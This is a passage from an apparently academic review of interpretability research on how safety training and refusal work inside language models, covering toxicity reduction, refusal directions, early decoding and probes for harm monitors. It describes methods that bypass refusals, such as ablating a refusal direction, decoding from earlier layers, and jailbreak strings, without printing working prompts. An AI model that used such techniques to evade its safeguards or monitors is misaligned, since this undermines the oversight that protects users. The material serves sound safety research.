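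Chen and colleagues showed that changing only the unembedding matrix can produce safe replies. When developers don't freeze the other layers, training changes them too. This is evidence against the simplest version of the output-stage view, in which safety training edits only the last layers. The broader view could still be right, because training for many purposes at once may change early layers for reasons unrelated to refusals. Researchers need to know which changes affect the unwanted content.

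### Fewer swear words from GPT-2

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues traced the effect of DPO on toxic language in GPT-2 medium. This 24-layer model is small and old by current standards and was not trained to refuse requests. The unwanted output was an insult or swear word in the continuation of a sentence, so the researchers could identify it as a particular token.

They first looked for the parts of the network that promote such words. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

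MLP(h) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here vᵢ is a fixed vector of weights that neuron i adds to the residual stream, and mᵢ is its activation, which depends on how well the hidden state matches another fixed vector, kᵢ. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that distinguished toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched for neurons whose vᵢ pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these vectors gave high scores to swear words when converted into vocabulary scores. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden states lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction affected the output.

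Each training example paired two generated continuations of a Wikipedia sentence: an ordinary one from GPT-2 as the preferred reply and a deliberately toxic one as the rejected reply. There were 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

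Training hardly changed the weights. Parameters before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic neurons still held the same vectors, but their activations had dropped. Small changes to many neurons in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream, so that it matched the toxic neurons' kᵢ less closely. Most of these earlier neurons were nearly inactive on the prompts, and each contributed very little to the shift. When the researchers made just seven toxic neurons easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, so the ability to produce toxic text was still stored.

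Lee and colleagues describe the toxic regions as "bypassed", a word that later authors often cite as evidence that safety training is superficial. Their results suggest that the trained model promotes the toxic word less within the network, not that it prepares the word as before and diverts it just before output, as "bypassed" could imply. They took 295 prompts for which the original model's next word was a particular swear word and used the logit lens to follow that word's probability through the network. In the original model, certain MLP layers raised it sharply. After DPO, the network raised it far less. A late filter would have left the rise in place and removed the word afterwards.

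This result is closer to the upstream view than to the output-stage view. It doesn't distinguish the upstream view from the intermediate one, because the logit lens could miss a toxic word that the network represents but doesn't favour. Avoiding a swear word also isn't much like withholding an answer, since a model can choose from many ordinary continuations instead, and GPT-2 had no question to answer or request to recognize.

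Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term explains why the changes were so small and widely spread. They contrast their result with 2023 experiments by Samyak Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a term. Those models learned "wrappers" in their late layers around abilities they already had. If the conjecture is right, supervised fine-tuning could produce output-stage mechanisms where DPO does not. But the two sets of experiments also used different models and tasks, and Lee and colleagues did not test the idea by varying the KL term.

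### Opposing contributions from the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models, using the same 24,576 pairs. To test how much of the effect the toxic neurons could explain, they took from each original model the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and set each neuron's activation to its average after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, this patch should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

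| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Original model with toxic neurons patched | Original model with four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from those of Lee and colleagues because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier.) The toxic neurons explained 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model they studied. Lee also co-wrote the later paper.

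The rest of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Toxicity falls when neurons pointing towards it become less active or neurons pointing away from it become more active. Yang and colleagues divided each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before training, which gave the four groups in the last column. Patching all four groups roughly matched the effect of DPO in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. Patching could exceed DPO's effect because the groups included only the 52–58% of neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. The other neurons contributed more after training, which offset part of the reduction.

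This changes how to interpret "bypassed" for the larger models. Part of the reduction in toxicity comes from neurons that counteract it, which resembles an override more than a failure to compute. But these neurons act across many layers, not in a final stage. The net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow with depth, though Yang and colleagues caution that this trend may be partly due to their probe coming from the last layer.

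The small effect of patching the toxic neurons could mean either that DPO left them as active as before, or that in a large model these 256 neurons, fewer than 0.05% of the total, never contributed much to toxic text. Only the first would suggest that the network still prepares toxic words and then outweighs them. The probe is also uncertain because it reduces toxicity to a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

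### What chat models inherit from their base models

Toxicity studies apply a single method to a base model. Released chat models have been through several methods, and researchers can compare them with their base models on several kinds of content at once. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, comparing each base model with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's finished chat model.

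To locate factual knowledge, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each as true or false. They copied hidden states from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer towards "true". In the Llama models, the maps for the base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The researchers had set the weaker half of the effects to zero, so this agreement is about where the stronger effects occur.

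Du and colleagues also copied hidden states from one model into another. States from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, while states from the trained model often failed in the base model. The chat model's later layers can evidently still use the base model's factual representations, and training has added new ones that the base model often cannot use. A probe fitted to the base Llama model classified statements as true or false in the chat model with 81–99% accuracy across six datasets, within four percentage points of a probe fitted to the chat model itself. Steering the chat model along the base model's truthfulness direction changed its answers about as well as steering it along its own.

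Refusal was the exception. The base Llama model refused 21% of harmful prompts, and the chat model refused 98%. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model instead left the rate at 95%. The two directions had little geometric similarity.

So training kept the mechanism for recalling facts and built a largely new one for refusing, as we would expect if refusals are a late addition to an otherwise unchanged computation. But these experiments used harmless true-or-false statements, which would not call for a refusal, so they don't show whether the model still uses the recall mechanism once it has recognized a question it will refuse.

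The comparison of confidence bears more directly on the final layers. Chat models often assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do. One possible cause is a change to the "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which make the next-token distribution flatter or sharper with little effect on how the tokens rank. Du and colleagues found mostly the same entropy neurons in base and chat models, with very similar properties, and concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. This rules out one mechanism in the final layers, but others remain possible.

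Labunets studied where the refusal direction comes from in the 1-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training steps on the first token of a refusal change the model's hidden states in ways that partly match the refusal direction and the wider set of directions involved in refusing. This is consistent with refusal training shaping the refusal mechanism, but the match is only partial, so other influences may also contribute.

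Checkpoints from a larger model, OLMo 3 7B, cover the whole of training and show how a related direction, the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts, develops. It changes markedly between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning, then stays much the same through the remaining stages. Directions taken from late pretraining checkpoints already have a modest effect on refusals in the finished model, but those taken after fine-tuning have a much stronger one. Even near the random starting point, when the network has learned almost nothing, a direction can separate the two sets of prompts with a probe score above 0.9 (where 0.5 is guessing), because the sets use different words. After a rewording that removed much of this difference, the early scores fell to about 0.6–0.8. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a concept of harm, or when it acquired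 one.

### Partisan content in a neutral model

Besides the hidden-state scores discussed earlier, Tam's political comparison includes an intervention. Tam added the same feature directions to layer 18 of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B while they completed 12 sentences. When the added feature was one associated with attacks on Joe Biden, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke", while the chat model described what the programmes were designed to do. A feature for progressive advocacy also changed the base model's text but left the chat model's balanced.

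The base model's response shows that the features can put political content into text, and the chat model's lack of response supports Tam's conclusion that training cut the causal path to the output. The partisan score shifted by the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as evidence that the internal representation still moves. The equal shift does not support this claim, because adding a fixed vector to a hidden state changes its score along a fixed direction by the same amount in any model.

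The chat model can still turn some changes at layer 18 into political content, which is evidence against a complete cut. When Tam pushed it along the full partisan direction in earlier work, instead of along single features, it produced more partisan text and sometimes reversed its stance. Either the later layers respond more weakly than in the base model, or they respond to a combination of features that no single one reproduces.

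The features active at layer 18, a little over halfway through the network, suggest that much of the difference between the two models arises before that point. Across 84 prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the chat model only 244. On an average prompt, the two shared 28% of their active features. A feature that Tam associates with formal, itemized writing contributed most to the chat model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. The chat model's hidden state at this layer therefore already reflects the style of the reply it will write. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chat model prepares the base model's partisan continuation and neutralizes it in the last few layers.

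### How much a small change in the weights can show

Researchers often cite the small size of weight changes as evidence that safety training is superficial. The numbers need some care. A cosine similarity of 0.99 sounds like near identity, but two vectors of length one with that similarity differ by

√(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

or 14% of their length. Lee and colleagues also reported the absolute differences, which were far smaller than this bound. A cosine alone doesn't establish that a change was negligible.

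Even a tiny change can have a large effect, because a transformer adds up thousands of terms and then applies nonlinear functions to the sum. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron receives a hidden state with 1,024 entries and multiplies each by a weight of size 0.1. If earlier layers shift every entry by only 0.01, always in the direction that opposes the weight, the neuron's input falls by

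1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1

Small weight changes could push a neuron's input from 0.8 to below zero. The neuron would nearly switch off, and everything in later layers that depended on it would change. Such changes are therefore compatible with the upstream view, and GPT-2's toxic neurons became less active in much this way.

Because safety training leaves nearly every weight vector close to where it was, it probably doesn't erase a large body of knowledge. The recovery of toxicity in GPT-2 confirms that at least the toxic content survived. The changes reach most of the network, but a refusal need not take effect where the weights changed. In GPT-2, the altered weights were mostly in neurons that were almost inactive, while the effect appeared in other neurons in later layers.

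Connecting the two requires exchanging parts of the computation between the trained and untrained models, as Laubrock did for negated statements.

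## Reading the refused answer from hidden states

Comparing weights shows where training changed a network, but not whether the network works out an answer before refusing to give it. Looking for the answer in the chat model's hidden states is more direct. Ghandeharioun and colleagues and Shrivastava and Holtzman both did this, and their papers have become the usual evidence for the view that safety training acts only at the output stage. Each recovered something the models had withheld, but neither found a finished answer inside a network while it was refusing.

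### Decoding the first word from an earlier layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chat, which Meta trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They took a standard collection of harmful requests, used a second language model to make them less obviously harmful, and set aside 100 for testing. They also used that second model to classify the replies, counting a reply as a response if it began to answer the request or only expressed willingness to answer.

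Their method, early decoding, is a version of the logit lens that changes the model's hidden states as well as reading them. It copies the hidden state at the last position of the prompt from an earlier layer to the final one, so the layers in between have no effect on the first word of the reply. The researchers tried this one layer at a time and also calculated a pooled rate, which counts a request as a success if decoding from any layer in roughly the upper two-thirds of the network produced a response.

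| Condition | Requests with a response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 39% |
| Early decoding, best single layer | 40% |
| Early decoding, pooled | 55% |
| Early decoding, pooled, after adding an unrelated direction | 70% |
| Early decoding, pooled, after subtracting that direction | 77% |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer from the 40% and 55% figures that harmful information often remains in earlier layers when the model writes a safe reply, and that safeguards in different layers catch different requests. But the paper separately reports that the model responded to 39% of these requests without any intervention, so the best single layer added one response on 100 requests.

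The pooled rate did rise, but it gives each request thirteen chances to succeed instead of one, because the researchers decoded from every second layer. Suppose that the 39 requests with an ordinary response kept it. Then 16 of the other 61 changed. If every layer had the same independent chance p of turning a refusal into a response, the chance needed to produce this result is

1 − (1 − p)¹³ = 16/61, which gives p ≈ 0.023

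So a disturbance that happened to derail a refusal 2.3% of the time would be enough. This figure is only a rough guide, because results from neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent. There is also some evidence that pooling doesn't always have such a large effect. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered the model towards different beliefs about the user, pooling across layers raised the response rate by only about 4% on average.

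The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation. As a control, they steered with a direction that represents a user who prefers coffee to tea. Steering alone changed the response rate little, to 45% or 40% depending on the sign. Steering combined with pooled early decoding gave rates of 70% and 77%, close to the highest rate for any direction they tried, 79%. A preference for coffee has no plausible connection with a hidden answer to a harmful request, so much of the pooled rate seems to come from disturbing the network.

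Even a clear gain would not show when the network worked out the answer, because early decoding supplies only the first token and the complete network writes the rest. One sample reply in the instructions for human raters opens with the meaningless fragment "tery." and continues with a numbered list of steps. The network produced those steps after the reply had opened without an apology. Because willingness to answer also counted as a response, the experiment measures the decision to comply more than the presence of a finished answer. The judgments were also noisy, with agreement among human raters at 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

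A second experiment in the paper has a fairer baseline because it includes only requests that the models had refused, 169 for Llama 2 chat and 157 for Vicuna, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. Three people rated each reply. Early decoding produced harmful replies more often than ordinary generation in both models, especially Vicuna, but it also produced incoherent replies more often. The researchers decoded from the first five of the 40 layers. In the factual prompts that Geva and colleagues studied, a network at that depth was still gathering associations at the subject's position and had not yet moved the answer to the last position. The result therefore supports the claim that refusal depends on later layers more strongly than the claim that the early layers already contained an answer.

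### What the middle layers favour

The plain logit lens can show a refusal forming across the layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, applied it to the last position of the prompt in seven chat models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat, the first layers decoded to meaningless tokens. Between about layers 16 and 24 of 32, harmless requests decoded to words such as "glad" and "good", and harmful ones to words such as "sorry" and "unsafe". The last layers turned these into the usual openings of an answer or a refusal. In the base model, the middle layers favoured formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request.

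In Llama 2 chat, the prediction already leaned towards refusal around the middle of the network, whereas the simplest version of the output-stage view implies a late switch from "Sure" to "Sorry". The harmful content never appeared in the lens's output, but this is weak evidence that it was absent, because the requests called for long texts and the lens can display only single tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how uniform these middle-layer words were. For each layer, they took the five highest-scoring tokens for each of N harmful prompts and let f(t) be the number of prompts whose top five included token t. With the sum running over the five most frequent tokens, consistency is

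C = (1/5) Σ f(t)/N

A value of 1 means that every harmful prompt led to the same five words. Averaged over eight middle and later layers, consistency was 0.81 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which complied with no harmful requests. It was 0.25 in the smaller of two Vicuna models, which complied with 11% of them. Across the seven models, the correlation between consistency and compliance was −0.52 for plain harmful requests and −0.81 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. With only seven models, the −0.52 correlation could easily be due to chance.

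To test whether the middle-layer state mattered, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a state from an unrelated, harmless request while the model chose its first token. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in the smaller Vicuna model, but only from 0% to 2% in the smaller Llama 2 chat model. The replacement state can't have contained the harmful answer, because it came from an unrelated request. Vicuna must have drawn the answer from the rest of the prompt and its own weights as it wrote, much as Llama 2 chat did after the fragment "tery."

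Lens readings can also make a refusal look later than it is. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) followed 17 refusals by a 28-layer chat version of Qwen2.5, all of which opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The word "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22 and always did by layer 23. But the model had already written "I'm", an unlikely start to a set of instructions, so the refusal had probably begun before "sorry" ranked first. The paper cautions that the reading shows when particular words rank first and does not identify the point at which the refusal is determined.

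Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, add a further complication. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of these models' deep-layer predictions while refusal words fell, whether or not the model went on to refuse. In these models an agreeable first word opens the chain of reasoning. A researcher who took it as a choice to comply would wrongly infer, when the model then refused, that the choice had been overridden.

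### Predicting refused values from a neutral sentence

Shrivastava and Holtzman avoided the problem of long replies by asking questions whose answers are numbers. They asked three chat models, two sizes of Gemma 2 and a 6-billion-parameter Yi, about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political figures and 1,000 invented people. Some questions had a sensitive but measurable answer, such as a country's homicide rate. Others had no reliable answer, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. The models often refused, so the researchers used jailbreaks to get a number for each entity. These numbers are the models' jailbroken answers and may not be true.

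They then gave each model the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of the entity, and saved the hidden state at the last token. If each row of a matrix A is the hidden state for one entity, and y lists the numbers from the jailbroken model, the probe's weights are

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty, set by λ, that discourages large weights. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's own numbers on held-out entities was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounted for about half of the variation in most cases and more than four-fifths in some. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. All of these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer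 did best on the test entities.

The models refused some of these questions more often than others. The larger Gemma refused every question about substance abuse in an occupation, 80% of those about IQ, 10% of those about the share of women, and none about yearly income. A strong correlation for the share of women is therefore mostly evidence about an answer the model usually gives.

The neutral sentence doesn't ask for the number, so even the best results show only that the weights store an association between the entity and the number, and that some of it becomes active whenever the name appears. They don't show that the network computes the number while refusing to give it. Shrivastava and Holtzman repeated the analysis with hidden states from the jailbreak prompts, but in those runs the model answered instead of refusing.

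Using the jailbreak states improved the predictions for most questions. With one of the two jailbreaks, nearly every correlation rose by more than 0.1. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the model may partly be making up a number in response to the prompt. It must do so for the invented people, since it has nothing to recall about them, and the probes were weaker there. They were also weaker for political figures. For countries, a probe might predict the "IQ" that a model gives from information about national wealth in the hidden state, and the jailbroken model might construct its reply from the same information. In that case the hidden state would contain the information behind a prejudiced answer but not the refused number itself.

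Some of the stored information evidently survives safety fine-tuning. The researchers fitted probes to the base models, which answered the questions without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the chat models' hidden states. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat models' numbers about as well as probes fitted to the chat models themselves, though others transferred poorly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found similar persistence for probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In four model families, the direction separating the two kinds turned by 17–34° between base and chat model, yet the base model's probe lost almost no accuracy. If rotation were the only change and the two groups formed round clouds of equal spread, the probe would keep a fraction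 of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30°.

To find out whether models use the stored values, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked for comparisons, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity and fitted a score s to every entity so that

P(model picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The scores followed the probe's predictions closely for two attributes of occupations, IQ and the share of women, with rank correlations above 0.7 in the larger Gemma. The paper describes this as evidence that the model actively uses the information. But the researchers also used a jailbreak to obtain the comparisons, and they did not test whether altering the hidden states changed them. The comparisons may depend on the value that the probe reads, or on something else that varies with it.

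### Layers that use a different code

Both views make predictions about what the logit lens will find, and its failures can favour either of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. The paper attributes such failures partly to "representational drift", meaning that the same information can lie along different directions in different layers. Its alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's hidden state into the last layer's code:

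pₗ = softmax(U(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The researchers fit a separate matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for every layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. With this translation, the early layers of GPT-Neo gave sensible predictions.

A refused answer that doesn't appear under the plain logit lens may therefore be present in a form the lens can't read. The lens is particularly unreliable in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that most of the lens's top guesses there fall outside the thousand most common tokens. Those less common tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary, so picking tokens almost at random would give the same result. Early decoding has the same weakness because it moves a hidden state to the last layer without translating it, which may explain why its replies from the first five layers were incoherent.

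The tuned lens has its own drawback for research on refusals. Researchers fit it to reproduce the model's final output, which for a chat model given a harmful request is a refusal. A lens fitted on such examples could turn an early sign that the request is harmful into the word "Sorry", even though the layer did not yet favour any reply. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked whether the tuned lens's early predictions were a product of the fitting, and concluded that they reflected what the layers contained. That check concerned how common the predicted words were, so it does not rule out the problem for refusals.

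### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe has weights of its own, so it can succeed by memorizing labels instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to detect this. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to a control task with arbitrary labels, which the network cannot represent and only the probe can learn. The difference is called selectivity:

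selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has probably found information in the hidden states. If it scores 93% on the control, the 95% is very weak evidence of that. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes had a larger gap between the two scores than probes with a hidden layer, despite similar accuracy on the real task. This supports the usual preference for simple probes.

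Frank ran controls of this kind for the probes of political sensitivity, which had scored 100% on the 48 prompts used to fit them. In Qwen3-8B, probes for food against technology, science against history, and geography against music matched that score in all twelve layers that Frank examined, and probes for randomly shuffled political labels matched it from layer 3 onwards. To fit the labels y of all 48 prompts exactly, a probe needs weights w that satisfy

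w·hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48

With 4,096 weights and 48 equations, some choice of weights fits any set of labels, as long as no hidden state is a linear combination of the others.

Real labels gave higher accuracy than shuffled ones only on prompts left out of the fitting. Frank fitted probes to five-sixths of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 73–100% across eight models with the real labels, and about 50%, the level of guessing, with shuffled labels. In a harder test, Frank left out a whole topic, such as Tiananmen or Tibet, and the probes still reached 94–100% at the best layer. However, Frank chose that layer after seeing the results, and some topics had only one sensitive prompt and one control. For GLM-4, a model from Zhipu, accuracy averaged 79% over a band of middle and later layers, compared with 95% at the best layer.

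The probes succeeded on held-out topics, so the models probably represent political sensitivity as a general category. This doesn't show that the category has a special role in refusing, since a probe that separates food from technology would probably pass the same test. Yi-1.5-9B also represented the sensitive topics but never refused them in English. Frank therefore ranks evidence from probes in four levels: separating the training examples, generalizing to held-out ones, changing behaviour through an intervention, and examining how the intervention fails. Shrivastava and Holtzman's correlations reach the second level, and Frank's ablations reach the third and fourth.

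Testing a classifier on held-out prompts is a weaker check when they share a superficial cue with the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues fitted simple classifiers that separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers, in both base and chat models. They concluded that language models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. However, their harmful prompts came from three published test sets and their harmless ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the two groups probably differed in style as well as in ethics. The classifiers performed no better than chance on the token vectors that enter the first layer, which Zhou and colleagues offered as evidence against overfitting. But that result was nearly inevitable, because a chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so the last position holds no information about the request before the first layer.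 One layer of attention is enough to bring in some of the request's words, and accuracy after that layer was already close to 80%.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that the accuracy of such probes was above 98% on prompts like those they were fitted on, but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from new sources. Tsatsos compared probes with classifiers that used only the text. On a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a computer process or to a person, the probes ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88–93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best text classifier. On a second set from other authors, the figures were 67–84% for the probes and 64% for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the requests in the second set that sounded harmful but were not. The probes had detected more than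 vocabulary, but they were responding partly to whether a request sounded harmful.

Comparisons with the text matter even more for probes meant to detect what a model knows. Earlier papers reported that probes could predict whether a model's answer would be correct with 80–90% accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may be picking up on the question rather than the model's state. In some question sets, for example, the questions the model can't answer tend to be about events too recent for its training data, so a probe could predict failure by recognizing a recent topic. The paper therefore compares every probe with a baseline that uses only the question's text, and notes that such controls remain rare.

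Some newer methods replace the probe with a language model that describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one to study how Llama 2 chat interpreted harmful requests. The describing model contains far more knowledge than a linear probe does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a describing model could do well on a common test without access to the other model's hidden states, and that its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge. If such a method produced the refused answer from the hidden state of a refusal, the describing model might have taken only the question from that state and answered it from its own knowledge.

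### Information that the network does not use

Even if a probe passes all these controls and finds the answer in a refusing model's hidden states, the network might not use that answer in what it does next. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a network uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how the network's predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it.

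This test works only if the removal is precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) re-examined the original removal method on three tasks. In two of them, removing random directions harmed the model's predictions more than removing the property did, so the drop in performance could have come from damage to the network. Two newer methods did not have this problem. With them, the model also recovered more of its performance when the researchers restored the property, which suggests that these methods had removed little else.

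Shrivastava and Holtzman could have applied the same test to their comparisons by removing the direction for IQ and asking the model again which occupation scores higher. The test does not work on a plain refusal. If researchers removed the answer from the hidden states of a model that was about to write "I'm sorry", it would probably write "I'm sorry" anyway, whether the network had left the answer unused or had selected it and then overridden it. To test whether a model uses the answer, researchers need either an intervention that allows the model to give it or a task in which withholding it changes the output, for example by causing a wrong choice between two options.

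## Locating the decision to refuse by patching and steering

To refuse a request, a network has to detect what kind of request it is and then produce a refusal. Researchers have intervened on open chat models to find which layers do each. Most of their experiments measure whether the model refuses, not whether it has computed the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the upstream and output-stage views. Finding a refusal signal in early or late layers doesn't show whether the model computed an answer, because it could compute one alongside an early signal or have none when a late signal appears.

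### One direction in the middle layers

Arditi and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in June 2024. For each of thirteen chat models, they compared the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions at every layer of the chat-template tokens that follow the user's message. From these comparisons, they kept the direction that most affected refusals. In every model, one direction was enough to prevent most refusals and to cause new ones.

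In nine of the thirteen models, the chosen direction came from a layer between 44% and 65% of the way through the network. The earliest was at 26%, in the largest Llama 2 model, and the latest was at 78%, in the largest Qwen model. The search left out the last fifth of the layers because removing a direction there might only block the words that open a refusal, such as "I" or "As".

A narrower test on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, is better evidence of where the decision to refuse occurs. Removing the direction from a short band of layers just past the middle worked about as well as removing it everywhere. Removing it only from later layers had little effect, so by then the network evidently carried the signal in some other form.

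Arditi and colleagues also identified the attention heads that add most to the refusal direction in this model. The top eight were all in layers 10 to 14 of 24, and they normally draw on the words of the instruction. When the researchers appended a string of characters that prevents refusals, the heads drew mostly on that string instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This result comes from one string in one model, but it suggests a route by which information about the request reaches the position where the reply begins.

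In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that several directions affect refusals, not just one, and that they do so independently of one another.

It was also unclear what the original direction represented. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous. The added direction might have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it might have caused only the refusal, which the model then justified with a plausible reason. Arditi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from how they computed the direction, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused.

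### Registering harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used cases in which chat models accept harmful instructions or refuse harmless ones. They took hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template text that marks the start of the reply. Both positions have access to the full instruction.

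At each position, they averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions that the model refused (m₁) and for harmless instructions that it accepted (m₂). They could then measure which group any other hidden state h resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₂)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states at the end of the prompt might instead still represent harm, with the model misclassifying exactly those instructions that it handles wrongly.

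To rule this out, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and steered with each. Adding either direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request, so testing on ordinary requests would not settle the question. They therefore designed a "reply inversion task", in which a model that represents a request as harmful should answer with an affirmative word. The prompt states the user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The researchers then compared the answers with and without steering.

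| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Something dangerous | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have changed the cake answer to "Certainly". The answer stayed "No", but this is weak evidence because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The dangerous request provides stronger evidence, because adding the direction there changed the answer to "No", the opposite of what a stronger representation of harm would produce. The direction seems to favour negative words whatever the question. Zhao later described its name as "mainly a functional description".

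The two directions were nearly but not entirely unrelated in Llama 2. Their cosine was about 0.1, while two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02. The steering result has been harder to reproduce in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the task in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23%, but none in a stricter version that matched the size of the intervention to a random control.

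Zhao and colleagues describe the reading at the end of the instruction as the model's "belief" about harm, and they used it to build a detector called Latent Guard. On some jailbreaks, this reading stayed high while the refusal signal fell. *HARC* (2026) is a fine-tuning method intended to make models safer by coupling the two directions.

### A judgment of harm or a plan to refuse

A score read from hidden states can combine a judgment of the request with the model's own plan to refuse it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, raised this objection in October 2026. They write the score for a prompt x as

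s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + error

where J is the judgment and P rises with the probability that the model will refuse. Models refuse mostly harmful requests, so J and P usually rise together, and a detector's accuracy can't show which of them it follows.

Mishra and colleagues separated them by using disagreements between models. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π_A be the chance that A's score ranks a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and define π_B in the same way. On these prompts, A refused exactly what B answered. If both models had the same score for every prompt, a π_A of 0.7 would force π_B to be 0.3, so the quantity

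Π = π_A + π_B − 1

would be zero. If each score followed its own model's decisions, both chances would be above one half and Π would be positive.

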